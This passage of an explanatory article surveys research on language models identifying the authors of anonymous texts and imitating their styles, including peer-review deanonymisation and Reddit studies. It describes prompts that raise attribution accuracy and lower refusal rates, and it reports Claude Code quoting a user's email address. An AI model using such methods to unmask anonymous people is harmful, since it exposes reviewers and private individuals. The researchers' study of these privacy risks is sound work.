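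Hu and colleagues' method doesn't separate style from subject. If one reviewer writes mostly about horror films, a sample from that reviewer will make any horror review more probable. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, found a way to hold the content fixed. They first have a model paraphrase each text in the driest possible style. "Bus late AGAIN, what a shocker" might become "The bus was late again, as expected." A base model then receives the plain version of a candidate's text, the candidate's original, and the plain version of the anonymous text. The score is the average log probability of the anonymous original:

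score(t₂ | t₁) = (1/n) × log P(t₂ | N(t₁), t₁, N(t₂))

Here t₁ is the candidate's text, t₂ is the anonymous one, n is its length in tokens, and N marks a plain version. The model already has the content of t₂ and mostly lacks the writer's way of wording it, so t₁ is useful only as far as it shows that wording. Leaving out the plain versions changed the results little on texts where topic revealed the author, but made them much worse where it didn't.

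They tried the method on fiction and on corporate emails. The 2018 fan fiction is like a harder version of the Oz case because all the anonymous stories are set in one fictional world and the candidates' known stories are set in others.

| Test set | Llama, 1 billion weights | Gemma, 4 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Best style embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiction (2012), 3 to 14 candidates | 44% | 61% | 71% | 57% |
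| Fan fiction (2018), 5 to 20 candidates | 52% | 63% | 70% | 63% |
| Fan fiction (2019), 9 candidates | 72% | 84% | 89% | 76% |
| Emails (2011), 26 or 72 candidates | 23% | 24% | 21% | 20% |

On fiction, accuracy rose steeply with model size, and the largest model beat embeddings trained specifically to tell authors apart. Model size made no difference on emails, and Miralles-González and colleagues attribute this to errors and inconsistencies in the email data.

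They also tried verification. Some texts are harder to predict regardless of who wrote them, so the researchers corrected each text's score using the scores it got when placed after each of ten other texts from the same collection. An investigator may not have such texts in a real case. The average F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed matches and false ones, rose from 67 to 72 to 75 as the models grew from 1 to 8 to 24 billion weights. Two methods that asked a 24-billion-weight model for the answer scored 57 and 30.

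These results are hard to reconcile with a strict single-voice account. If a model predicted everyone's text in the same averaged voice, an anonymous story would get about the same score after any candidate's sample, and accuracy would be close to chance once the content was fixed. Instead, one sample changes the predictions in the right direction, and on fiction it does so more reliably in larger models. It is less clear how the model uses the sample. It might infer what sort of person is writing, or it might just predict more dashes after a sample that contains many. Larger models could well be better at both.

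### Predicting an author and writing like one

Picking the right author requires only that their score be the highest, even by a tiny margin. In Hu and colleagues' example of a film review, a gap of only 0.6% of the total log probability made one reviewer hundreds of times as likely as the other. The gap could be this small even if the model had learned a lot about both reviewers, because real writers also agree about most words. To judge how much it had learned, one would need to know how large the gap would be for a perfect model of both, which nobody knows. But attribution can be highly accurate even when a model has learned only a small part of a writer's style.

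Stropkay and colleagues' models have the same limitation. The researchers chose the stopping point of 3.0 after looking at samples from the two Oz models, but they didn't test whether any model's prose would pass for its author's.

Evidence on what models write is mixed. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) split human texts in two and compared the real second halves with models' continuations of the first halves. Many models drifted far from the original style, but some stayed very close to it with the right prompt and settings. But the comparison uses average shifts across many texts, so a model could match the average without matching any individual writer.

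Models' prose also tends to be too predictable. If a model matched human writers perfectly and sampled directly from its predictions, it would predict its own text about as well as it predicts theirs. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that models' continuations of stories are considerably more predictable than the professionals' text. Training models to follow instructions widened the gap in at least 18 of 22 comparisons.

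*PersonalBench* (2026) tested imitation by giving models samples of an author's writing and explicit instructions to match the style. Texts by the same model had similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.92 with one another, but only 0.45 to 0.49 with the real authors' writing. The paper argues that a prompt can't shift a model's output far enough, however good the instructions are. The attribution results show that a single sample shifts a model's probabilities enough to pick one reviewer out of fifty, but a shift of that size may still leave most of the model's word choices unchanged.

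## Naming the writer of a single unseen text

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into several chatbots and asked who had written them. The column was about *Servant of the People*, a Ukrainian television comedy. Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper. ChatGPT named the columnist Matthew Yglesias, and Gemini named the blogger Scott Alexander.

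This task is harder than the one Hu and colleagues set, because Piper supplied no writing samples and no list of names. Any link between the passage and her had to come from the model's weights. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she explains how she checked that nothing else had revealed her identity. She used a private mode with no stored information about her, and a friend got the same answer on his own computer. She also got the same answer through the API, which lets programmers query a model directly.

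The opening of a political column rules out many writers, so Piper next tried kinds of writing she had never published. Opus 4.7 named her from a report on a pupil's progress in writing and from a film review. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to name her, while ChatGPT attributed the same novel to K. J. Parker, an established fantasy writer. Opus 4.7 also named her from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, though she admits that its subject, competitive debating, may have helped. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes a similar report by the columnist Megan McArdle that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science-fiction novel to name her.

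Claude failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names, but its wrong answers followed a pattern. When Piper gave it messages that one friend had posted in a private group chat, it guessed two other members of the chat, Piper herself and another close friend of the writer. Given more passages, it named more mutual friends. Piper thinks that people pick up habits of style from their circle. If so, the model had learned a type of writer without learning this particular woman, much like a network that represents Hamilton only as an "American political essayist of the 1780s". One of Piper's readers suggested instead that Piper is a good guess because she is one of the few people who ask Claude to identify authors.

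### What the request gives away

Patrick Stevens, a blogger far less well known than Piper, repeated the test with a newly written description of a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move. According to Stevens's *Claude knows who you are*, Opus 4.7 reliably gave the right name. Stevens estimates that the model's training data contains perhaps three passing comments connecting Stevens with the sport, so the subject alone could hardly have identified the writer.

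But the prompt also included more than a hundred words in which Stevens described earlier experiments of the same kind, which few people run. The model never produced the name from this introduction alone. Stevens calls the result "a pure stylometric exercise", which is a little too strong, since the test doesn't separate the effect of the passage from that of the introduction.

In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Finnish researcher Olli Järviniemi put the same question to the model many times and counted the answers. One input was two short chat messages, translated from Finnish, about testing whether Claude recognises people ("truesight" is online slang for that ability). Out of 30 answers, 12 named Järviniemi, one named an "Oliver Järviniemi", and 17 named Kaj Sotala, another Finn who writes on the same forum. Very few Finns write about such tests, so the model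 probably relied mostly on the content of the messages.

Style seems to have mattered more in a 500-word English text about the philosophy of science. Järviniemi shortened it from the end until the model stopped giving the right name, and removing one sentence lowered the score from 6 out of 12 to 0. That sentence added little about the subject but was oddly constructed, with a "not because" clause inserted after "partly".

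Without a list of candidates, a model also needs some idea of who is likely before it reads the text:

P(author | text) ∝ P(text | author) × P(author)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last factor is the author's starting probability. Opus 4.7 seems to give a few bloggers high starting probabilities. When Järviniemi gave it one sentence saying only that a topic had come up in a discussion with the writer's mother, its most common specific guess was Scott Alexander. If Alexander starts out 20 times as probable as Piper, she becomes the more probable author only when the passage is more than 20 times as probable if she wrote it as if he did. That is slightly more evidence than one "upon" provides for distinguishing Hamilton from Madison.

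The same default appeared when the blogger dynomight gave a new post to ten chat models before publishing it. Two named dynomight, and five named Scott Alexander. A reader then tried a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, by pasting in the post followed by the word "Author:". The model continued with dynomight's name, spelled with a long row of extra i's, as on an old subscription form on the blog. One post is weak evidence, but it agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that base models attribute texts more accurately than their chat versions.

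Post-training may also explain why Stevens got worse results with the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8. Stevens tried prompts as close as possible to the ones that had worked, but the new model refused much more often, and its guesses were all wrong. Other users got mixed results. Some suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to avoid naming private people, while others thought it was somewhat weaker than its predecessor.

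A model that fails to name a writer may still be able to recognise them, because results can depend heavily on how someone asks. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested this in *Frontier models need only one text* with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. They gave it 500 Reddit comments and asked for the usernames. When they put a short question through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the model got 22 right and declined to answer 443 times. The same question through the API produced 157 correct names, and a longer prompt that asked for evidence before a name produced 181.

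### Fifteen thousand unpublished reviews

Desai and colleagues use that longer prompt for most of their paper on human writers. The model receives one text, lists its evidence with quotations, and gives a name and a confidence level. It has no candidates, writing samples or web access. By contrast, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) used web search and pools of candidates to match accounts across sites. Desai and colleagues queried the models through APIs because, in an early run, Claude Code had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text by that person.

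A model could also succeed by remembering a text together with its byline. To prevent this, the researchers used unpublished texts, or texts that appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The largest set is 15,136 peer reviews for ICML 2020, a major machine-learning conference. In peer review, experts assess a submitted paper, usually without revealing their names to its authors. Coauthor Hal Daumé III, who had helped run the conference's programme, did all the tests on these reviews himself so that his colleagues never saw them. Six researchers also contributed 398 of their own unpublished reviews.

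The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person. For papers, naming any coauthor counted as correct, and for Reddit the model had to give the exact username.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15,136 ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| 398 other unpublished reviews | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
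| 1,559 published journal reviews | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| 120 language-processing papers | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| 206 stories and novel excerpts | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,258 Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The ICML reviews came from 3,342 people, so a random pick among them would be right about 0.03% of the time. Fable 5.2 scored 55.5% when the researchers accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and 50.2% when they required exact matches. The figures for journal reviews are low partly because about half of those reviews were machine-written, according to the AI-text detector Pangram. With those reviews excluded, Fable 5.2 named 39% of the reviewers, and it named 78% in journals of the Nature family, which tend to choose prominent experts.

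People find it very hard to name the writer of a single unseen text. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), Gloire and Mitra asked human researchers and language models to pick a paper's author from a few experts in closely related fields. The researchers were right 11% of the time and the models 42%.

Anyone trying to unmask an ICML reviewer could also use the conference's published list of reviewers. On 2,000 of the reviews, adding the list's 3,672 names to the prompt raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. When the right name was on the list, the model picked it about nine times in ten. This suggests that in many of its failures without the list, the model could probably have recognised the right name but didn't come up with it. Some of the gain must also come from elimination,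 since the list excludes the many machine-learning researchers who didn't review that year.

Fable 5.2's confidence levels separate recognition from guesswork fairly well. Across the journal reviews, papers, stories and Reddit comments, it gave a quarter of its answers a confidence of at least 25%, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and given a confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek's model reported an average confidence of 43% but was right only 5% of the time.

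Repeated runs show a similar split. The researchers gave Fable 5.2 each Reddit comment five times. It was right all five times on 25% of the comments and wrong all five times on 63%, and its results varied on only 12%. If the model had only a vague idea of most writers, its results would probably have varied on many more comments.

### Style or content

An expert's text contains many clues to its writer besides style, most obviously references to the writer's own work. Only 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews contained such a reference, but Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these, compared with 17% of the rest. Reviews with such references account for roughly a quarter of its correct answers. It was right for 72% of papers that cited their authors' earlier work and 42% of those that didn't.

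Knowing who works on what also helps a model considerably in identifying a paper's authors, as the test on 34 recent papers showed. Its comparison of keywords, abstracts and full texts isn't perfectly even, because the prompts differed. Given the keywords or the abstract, Opus 5.5 had to name two researchers who work on the problem, and the prompt said this was not a question about who wrote the paper. The researchers asked for the likely authors only when they supplied the full text. Even so, the title and abstract were enough to identify an author 53% of the time, without any body text to show how the authors write at length.

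Journal reviews allow a better test because reviewers don't choose the subject of the papers they assess. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract and 28% of the time from the review itself, so almost all the identifying information was in what the reviewer wrote.

That still includes opinions and specialist knowledge as well as phrasing. One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* described themselves as primarily a wellbeing researcher. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer, and its explanation combined this remark with the British spelling, some slightly foreign syntax and a specialist's view of how economic growth affects happiness.

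The models' explanations may not show which clues led to correct answers. The researchers used GPT-6.1 Sol to sort what the explanations mentioned for 5,000 ICML reviews. When Fable 5.2 was right, it more often mentioned the reviewer's technical reasoning or references to earlier work. When it was wrong, it more often mentioned the format that all peer reviews share (a correlation of −0.36 with accuracy). Fable 5.2 may have recognised reviewers by the content of their reviews, but the same pattern could also appear if it relied on other clues, because a model that recognises nobody has little to write about except the format.

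A more basic problem is that an explanation need not describe how the model reached its answer. Piper found that the reasons for correct guesses were often nonsense. In one, Claude claimed that people in the effective altruism movement, which Piper has ties to, famously love the film she had reviewed. The explanations of the ICML reviews were more accurate. Another model found support for 96% of the 5,414 factual claims it could check by web search. But a true statement about a reviewer may still be a justification the model produced after recognising the prose.

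Changing the style and keeping the content is more direct. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text so that its author would be harder to identify while the meaning stayed the same. They made two versions of each and averaged the results. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell everywhere, but by very different amounts:

| Texts | Original | Rewritten | Share of correct answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
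| Unpublished reviews by six researchers | 41.2% | 15.6% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 29% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 19% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

The small drop for papers fits the test with titles and abstracts, since a rewritten paper keeps its method, its results and most of its references to earlier work. The drop was largest for the unpublished reviews, which suggests that wording matters a lot there. The small drop for stories is more surprising. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Characters, plots and preoccupations apparently identify a well-known fiction writer even after another model has rewritten the prose.

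These losses are only a rough measure of how much style contributed. A light rewrite can leave an author's sentence patterns in place, which would make style look less important than it is. But a rewritten text may also be harder to attribute simply because it sounds like AI. The prompt specified a human author, and the models did very badly on texts that Pangram labelled as machine-written, naming the reviewers of only 1 to 4% of such journal reviews. The rewriting may also have dropped small details that identified the writer. Either effect would exaggerate the role of style.

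### Who gets recognised

How much a person has written in public matters more than anything else the researchers measured. For each Reddit comment, they counted its author's posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year. Fable 5.2 named 2% of the accounts with none, 13% of those with 1 to 50, 33% of those with 51 to 200, 54% of those with 201 to 500, and 69% of those with more than 500. Accuracy also varied a lot between forums. It was 79% in one about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology, perhaps because AI companies choose more programming text for training.

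For fiction, the researchers grouped writers by how many ratings their books had on Goodreads. Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 4% of the stories by writers without a Goodreads profile, and half of those by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings. It identified the author of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings. One of these was a new story by Joyce Carol Oates in *The New Yorker*, which the model attributed to her with 93% confidence.

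Farrell and colleagues compare models to lossy images, which suggests that training would discard information about people who supply a tiny part of the data. The Reddit results only partly support this. If comments average 100 words, an account with 500 comments in a year has produced 50,000 words, which may be well under a millionth of the training text. Most of these people are not famous, yet the strongest model has kept enough about many of them to match a new comment to the right username. It has kept far less about people who post a few times a month.

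Nobody outside the companies that train the models can check how much of a given person's writing is in the training data, so the researchers gave a model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They averaged two ratings for each person. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named 0% of the reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those it rated 3. On stories, Opus 5.5 named 40 of the 71 authors it rated 1.5 or higher and 1 of the 135 it rated lower.

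The rating was also a better predictor than any outside measure. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings separated the accounts it could name from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for activity in the forum. Among accounts with similar activity, it named 17 to 56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the rest. For the ICML reviewers, the best outside measure was how often a reviewer's name appears near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large open collection of training text. Its correlation with accuracy was only 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers a reviewer had published and 0.11 for their citations.

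A model can't answer with a username it can't recall, so it will always do badly on those accounts, whatever it has learned about style. It might still have learned how some of those people write without connecting the style to a name.

The researchers' test of reasoning effort gives some support to this possibility. They varied this setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, on 442 comments by 216 Reddit accounts. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as very familiar, accuracy was 88% at the lowest setting and 89% at the highest. For those it rated as only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. The weights evidently held information about these people that the model often failed to retrieve. For unfamiliar accounts, accuracy rose only from 0% to 8%.

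A model that scores low on unfamiliar writers may still be able to tell them apart. When Hu and colleagues supplied a sample by each candidate, a model could pick the right film reviewer out of 50 without needing any information about them from its training.

### Writing as a Reddit user from the username alone

A model that has stored what a person's writing is like might be able to produce that writing as well as recognise it. Desai and colleagues tested this on 565 Reddit accounts. They gave Opus 5.5 a username and the name of a forum, without any of the person's comments, and asked for two comments in that person's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each imitation. An account counted as a success if the model gave its username for at least one of the two.

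| Did Opus 5.5 rate the account as familiar? | Did it name the account from real comments? | Accounts | Imitations traced to the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Yes | No | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| No | Yes | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| No | No | 149 | 0 |

The same model wrote the imitations and judged them, which weakens the test. Suppose it wrongly associates a username with long complaints about compilers. It will write such a complaint when asked to imitate that user, and may well give the same username when it reads the complaint. This would count as a success, even though the real person writes nothing like that.

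Shared mistakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the 219 accounts in the second row. The model rated these accounts as familiar but could not name them from their real comments, so any idea it had of them was probably wrong or too vague to use. If shared mistakes were enough, imitations of many of these accounts should have worked too, but only 4% did. Imitations worked mainly where the model could already recognise the person's real writing.

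It is less clear whether the model reproduced each person's style or only their subject matter. Someone who always writes about their own programming language is easy to recognise by subject, and so is an imitation that mentions the language. The researchers didn't hold the topic fixed or measure how close the imitations were to the real comments in style. Naming the target also shows only that it was the model's best guess, which is attribution, a much easier standard than a same-author threshold. Each account had two chances, so if these were independent and equally likely to succeed, a rate of 45% per account corresponds to about one comment in four. Using a different model as judge, or a style embedding to compare the imitations with the person's real comments, would give a better idea of how good the imitations were.

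Despite these doubts, Opus 5.5 could sometimes use a username alone to write something that it could trace back to a particular person. It never did this for the 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor recognised. Together with the results on familiarity, this makes it likely that models store individual profiles, covering both style and subject matter, of people with a lot of writing in their training data, and little or nothing about how anyone else writes.

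## Imitating ordinary people from a few samples

When Opus 5.5 imitated 565 Reddit users from their usernames alone, it could rely only on its memory of them. Memory isn't enough to imitate most people, so anyone who wants a chatbot to write like an ordinary person has to give it some of that person's writing. If the simulator account is right, a good sample should be enough, even for someone whose work was never in the training data.

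### Four hundred everyday writers

In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), Wang, Tripto and colleagues tested this on 400 people: 150 employees of the energy company Enron, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 Reuters journalists. They took about 40,000 real texts by these people and had GPT-4.1 summarise each one. A second model then received the summary and five other randomly chosen texts by the same author, and had to write the piece in that author's style. Six models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek each produced about 40,000 imitations. Four of them also wrote from the summaries alone, as a control.

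The researchers judged the results in four ways. An attribution network, trained on the authors' real texts, ranked the most likely authors, and it counted as a success if the target was in the top five. A verification network compared each imitation with the real text that had been summarized and predicted whether the same person wrote both. The researchers also built a statistical profile of each author from features such as word categories and punctuation, and measured how far any text was from that profile. The AI-text detector GPTZero labelled each text as human or machine-written.

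The results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash are typical in their pattern, though it did better than most of the others:

| Percentage of texts | News | Email | Reddit | Blogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributed to the target, no samples | 87.7 | 28.9 | 19.1 | 19.6 |
| Attributed to the target, five samples | 92.2 | 59.6 | 35.6 | 44.3 |
| Attributed to the right author, real texts | 94.9 | 79.8 | 89.7 | 95.5 |
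| Verified as the target's, no samples | 93.9 | 86.0 | 53.3 | 10.4 |
| Verified as the target's, five samples | 97.4 | 96.4 | 65.9 | 21.3 |
| Labelled human, no samples | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Labelled human, five samples | 20.5 | 54.3 | 20.8 | 18.7 |
| Labelled human, real texts | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 99.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate people's styles in structured writing such as news and email, and struggle with blogs and forums.

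The control shows that the news results can't be taken as evidence of stylistic imitation, though. Without seeing any of a journalist's writing, the model wrote articles that the network attributed to that journalist 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The match can't come from style, but each journalist covers a particular beat, which the summary reveals. Haining Wang's survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023, since revised) describes an experiment by Malik and Awan that points the same way. Heavy rewriting by a language model cut attribution accuracy by 66.5 percentage points on blogs but made no significant difference on Reuters news.

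The gain from adding samples is a better guide to imitation than the totals. Adding samples raised attribution scores by 31 points on email, 25 on blogs, 16 on Reddit and only 4 on news, where the imitations look best.

Even the gain may not be all style, because five emails also contain names, projects and sign-offs that a model can reuse. There is a hint of this in a follow-up test on a smaller set of texts, where attribution fell from 69% to 36% on email and from 44% to 22% on blogs when the researchers chose samples on the same topic as the target text instead of at random. They suggest that samples on one topic show less of an author's stylistic range. But random samples also include more of the author's usual subjects, which the attribution network could recognise.

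Increasing the number of writing samples from two to ten made little difference on any of the four measures. Either two samples already contain everything these models can use, or something other than a lack of information limits them.

The measures also differ on which domain is hardest. In the follow-up tests, 83% of the blog imitations were closer to their target's statistical profile than to other authors' profiles, about the same as for real blog posts (82%), but the verification network accepted only 19% of the imitations. These results are compatible because the profile test is a form of attribution, which is easier to pass than verification. The researchers also trained a separate verification network for each domain, so the networks may differ in strictness. The email network accepted 86% of texts by a model with no access to the author's writing.

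### One hundred Amazon reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara, who set the same-author threshold of 0.2648 for product reviews, told their models only which product category to write about, and always chose one that was missing from the samples. This makes it much harder to mistake shared subject matter for shared style.

They also chose targets who should be easy to imitate. From 2,144 Amazon reviewers, they picked the 100 whose reviews varied least in style, as measured by the LUAR embedding. The distance between any two reviews by one of these people is below the threshold. Each person's six most typical reviews are 0.131 apart on average, compared with 0.197 for all same-author pairs and 0.371 for pairs by different people.

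The researchers split each person's six reviews at random into two sets of three, each about 2,100 words long. From each set, each model wrote one new review with a simple prompt and another with a complex prompt. In the simple prompt, the researchers asked the model to learn the person's style and write a review of 600 to 900 words. In the complex one, they told the model that it was an expert mimic, listed things to match, such as sentence rhythm and level of detail, and forbade it to copy sentences or phrases. This produced 400 imitations per model and 2,400 in all. The six models were available in January 2026, so they are older than the ones that can name thousands of peer reviewers.

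| Model | Mean distance, simple prompt | Mean distance, complex prompt | Mean of the two | Imitations under the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.305 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.448 | 0.450 | 0.449 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.466 | 0.451 | 0.458 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.487 | 0.480 | 0.484 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.447 | 0.532 | 0.490 | 1.5% |

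One figure here differs from the published one. Gupta and Ishihara report an overall mean of 0.4350 for GPT 5.2 Pro and rank it third. But their means for the two prompts, 0.4661 and 0.4505, average 0.4583, which would put it behind GPT 5.2. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, so the order of these two models is uncertain.

The failures are clear whichever number is right. Claude's imitations were about as far from their targets as a stranger's reviews, and those by the GPT models, DeepSeek and Grok were even further away. The more elaborate prompt made little difference, except for Grok, which did much worse with it.

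A model that wrote like the average reviewer should have done better than this, as a rough calculation shows. With each text as an arrow of length 1, the similarity of two texts is 1 minus their cosine distance. Averaging many arrows gives a shorter one, because they point in different directions. For two different people the mean similarity is 0.629, which is the square of the length of the average arrow for all reviewers, 0.793. For two texts by one person it is 0.803, so the average arrow for a typical individual has a length of 0.896. Now imagine a reviewer whose average arrow points in exactly the same direction as everyone's, and who varies from one review to the next as much as other people do:

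mean similarity to other people's reviews = 0.793 × 0.896 = 0.711

That is a distance of 0.29, slightly closer than Gemini got and much closer than the rest. The calculation assumes that the embedding of an average style is the average of the individual styles' vectors, and that the 100 chosen reviewers are not unusual. If it is roughly right, most of these models were writing in a voice further from reviewers than reviewers are from one another, not in a blend of reviewers' voices. Gupta and Ishihara suggest that a model may need to learn how people write in a genre before it can imitate one of them, and they didn't include the conventions of Amazon reviews in their prompts.

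The same calculation makes Gemini's success rate less impressive. If the imaginary reviewer's distances were spread out as much as the real ones, roughly a third of the reviews would fall under the threshold, about the same share as for Gemini. So a model could get this score by sounding like an average customer, without capturing anyone in particular. Ruling that out would require checking whether each imitation was closer to its target than to the other 99 reviewers.

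LUAR may also not separate style from content well. In Rivera Soto and colleagues' benchmark of style embeddings, this version of LUAR scored 76 out of 100 for finding an author's other texts, but only 21 on tasks that require ranking texts by style, some of which include a decoy on the same topic. Another embedding, StyleDistance, scored 50 and 44. In the Amazon study, though, the same-author pairs used to set the threshold also covered different product categories, so a change of subject alone shouldn't make an imitation fail.

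### Copying mistaken for style

Gemini's imitations were closer to their targets largely for a simpler reason. It copied.

Gupta and Ishihara searched the imitations for sentences from the samples. They found 743 exact matches in Gemini's reviews with the simple prompt and 690 with the complex one, which forbade copying. For comparison, they checked each person's first three reviews against the other three and found 58 exact matches across all 100 people.

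These totals understate the difference because the human count covers more reviews. Each Gemini count covers 200 imitations, each checked against three samples, and averages between three and four copied sentences per review. The human count covers 300 reviews, each checked against three others, and averages about one repeated sentence in every five reviews. If near-copies that share at least 70% of their characters are included, Gemini's figure rises to about 12 matches per review, while the human figure stays below 1.

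Some of the copied sentences would fit any product, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". In other cases Gemini kept a sentence and changed the noun. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The researchers measured such reuse by the sequences of three words that two sentences share, as a fraction of all the different three-word sequences in either:

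overlap = shared sequences / all different sequences = 5/10 = 0.5

Each person's highest overlap averaged 0.33 for their own reviews, over 0.90 for Gemini, and between 0.09 and 0.29 for the other models.

A style embedding can't distinguish copying from imitation. A program that stitched together sentences from the samples would probably pass the same-author test easily, because the reviewer wrote those sentences.

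Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, give a useful way of describing what copying leaves out. They treat an author's texts as the product of two things, what the author tends to write about and how the author words it. In simplified form:

P(text | author) = Σ P(content | author) × P(text | content, author)

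The sum runs over everything the author might want to say. The second factor is style, and a model has learned it if it can word new content as the author would. A model that copies can produce very probable texts by an author without having learned how that author would describe anything else.

Copying may not explain all of Gemini's lead. A direct test would be to delete the copied sentences and measure the distances again. There is some indirect evidence that copying contributed, since Gemini's imitations came closer to their targets for people whose samples shared more words with the imitation (a correlation of about −0.4 between shared words and distance). No other model showed this pattern, and for DeepSeek the relationship was weakly reversed.

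Most of the other models copied too little. Real people repeat themselves, and Claude and the two GPT models reused their targets' sentences less often than the targets did. Grok reused them about as often as a person would with the simple prompt, but almost never with the complex one. DeepSeek was at or slightly above the human rate after allowing for the different number of reviews. A favourite sign-off or a stock complaint is part of how someone writes, so a model that follows an instruction never to reuse a phrase is doing something the real author wouldn't. When Grok followed it, its exact matches fell from 38 to 2 and its mean distance rose from 0.447 to 0.532. This may be a coincidence, since GPT 5.2 Pro also copied less with the complex prompt but got slightly closer.

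Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, had models rewrite about 10,000 texts in ten languages in the style of a sample, producing two versions of each. Three people rated how well every version matched the sample's style and, separately, how much "leakage", or unwanted content from the sample, it contained. The average style rating was 1.53 on a scale from 0 to 4, and 1.52 for English. Leakage was low, so the models mostly avoided copying, but their rewrites didn't sound much like the sample.

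That agrees with the embedding results for most of the Amazon imitations, though the ratings varied a lot between languages, from 1.03 for Greek to 2.42 for Swahili. Jangra and de Wynter also compared 32 automatic measures with the human ratings. For style, each measure was weak by itself, and the best combination did about twice as well as the best single measure, so any result that depends on one embedding needs some caution.

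### Consistent reviewers and recognisable models

Some of the 100 reviewers were easier to imitate than others, and the best predictor was how consistent their reviews were. The more a person's six reviews differed from one another, the further the imitations were from their target, with rank correlations of 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and 0.38 to 0.45 for Grok and the GPT models. DeepSeek's correlation of 0.23 was not statistically significant.

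This is partly geometric, because any text, imitation or not, will tend to be further from a scattered set of reviews than from a tight one around the same centre. But a real effect is also plausible, since three similar reviews give a model a clearer pattern to imitate than three dissimilar ones.

Distinctive writers were neither easier nor harder to copy. Gupta and Ishihara measured distinctiveness by how far a person's reviews were from those of the most similar other reviewers. Its correlations with imitation distance ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and none was significant. If the models had always written like an average reviewer, we would expect unusual people to be harder to copy. But this measure doesn't test that directly, because a person can write differently from even the most similar reviewers without being especially far from the average.

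It was easier to tell which model had written an imitation than to tell whom it was imitating. The researchers trained classifiers to sort the imitations and the real reviews into seven groups, one for each model and one for humans. The classifiers were right about 87% of the time, whether they used word counts or LUAR. No reviewer's texts, real or imitated, appeared in both training and testing, so the classifiers must have learned habits that each model kept while imitating different people. They recognised more than 95% of the human reviews. Gemini was the hardest to identify, at under 74%. The classifiers most often mistook its reviews for human ones, as one would expect if humans had written many of its sentences.

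Some of that accuracy may come from how the systems format text rather than how they write. The most useful words for the classifiers were mostly contractions, and several, including "don't" and "I've", appear twice in the list, most likely because some texts had straight apostrophes and others had curly ones.

Still, the Amazon results are strong evidence against the view that a chatbot will write like any author whose work it is shown. They are weaker evidence against the simulator account of pretrained models, because all six systems were assistants and post-training may have limited their ability to imitate.

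### Continuing someone's text

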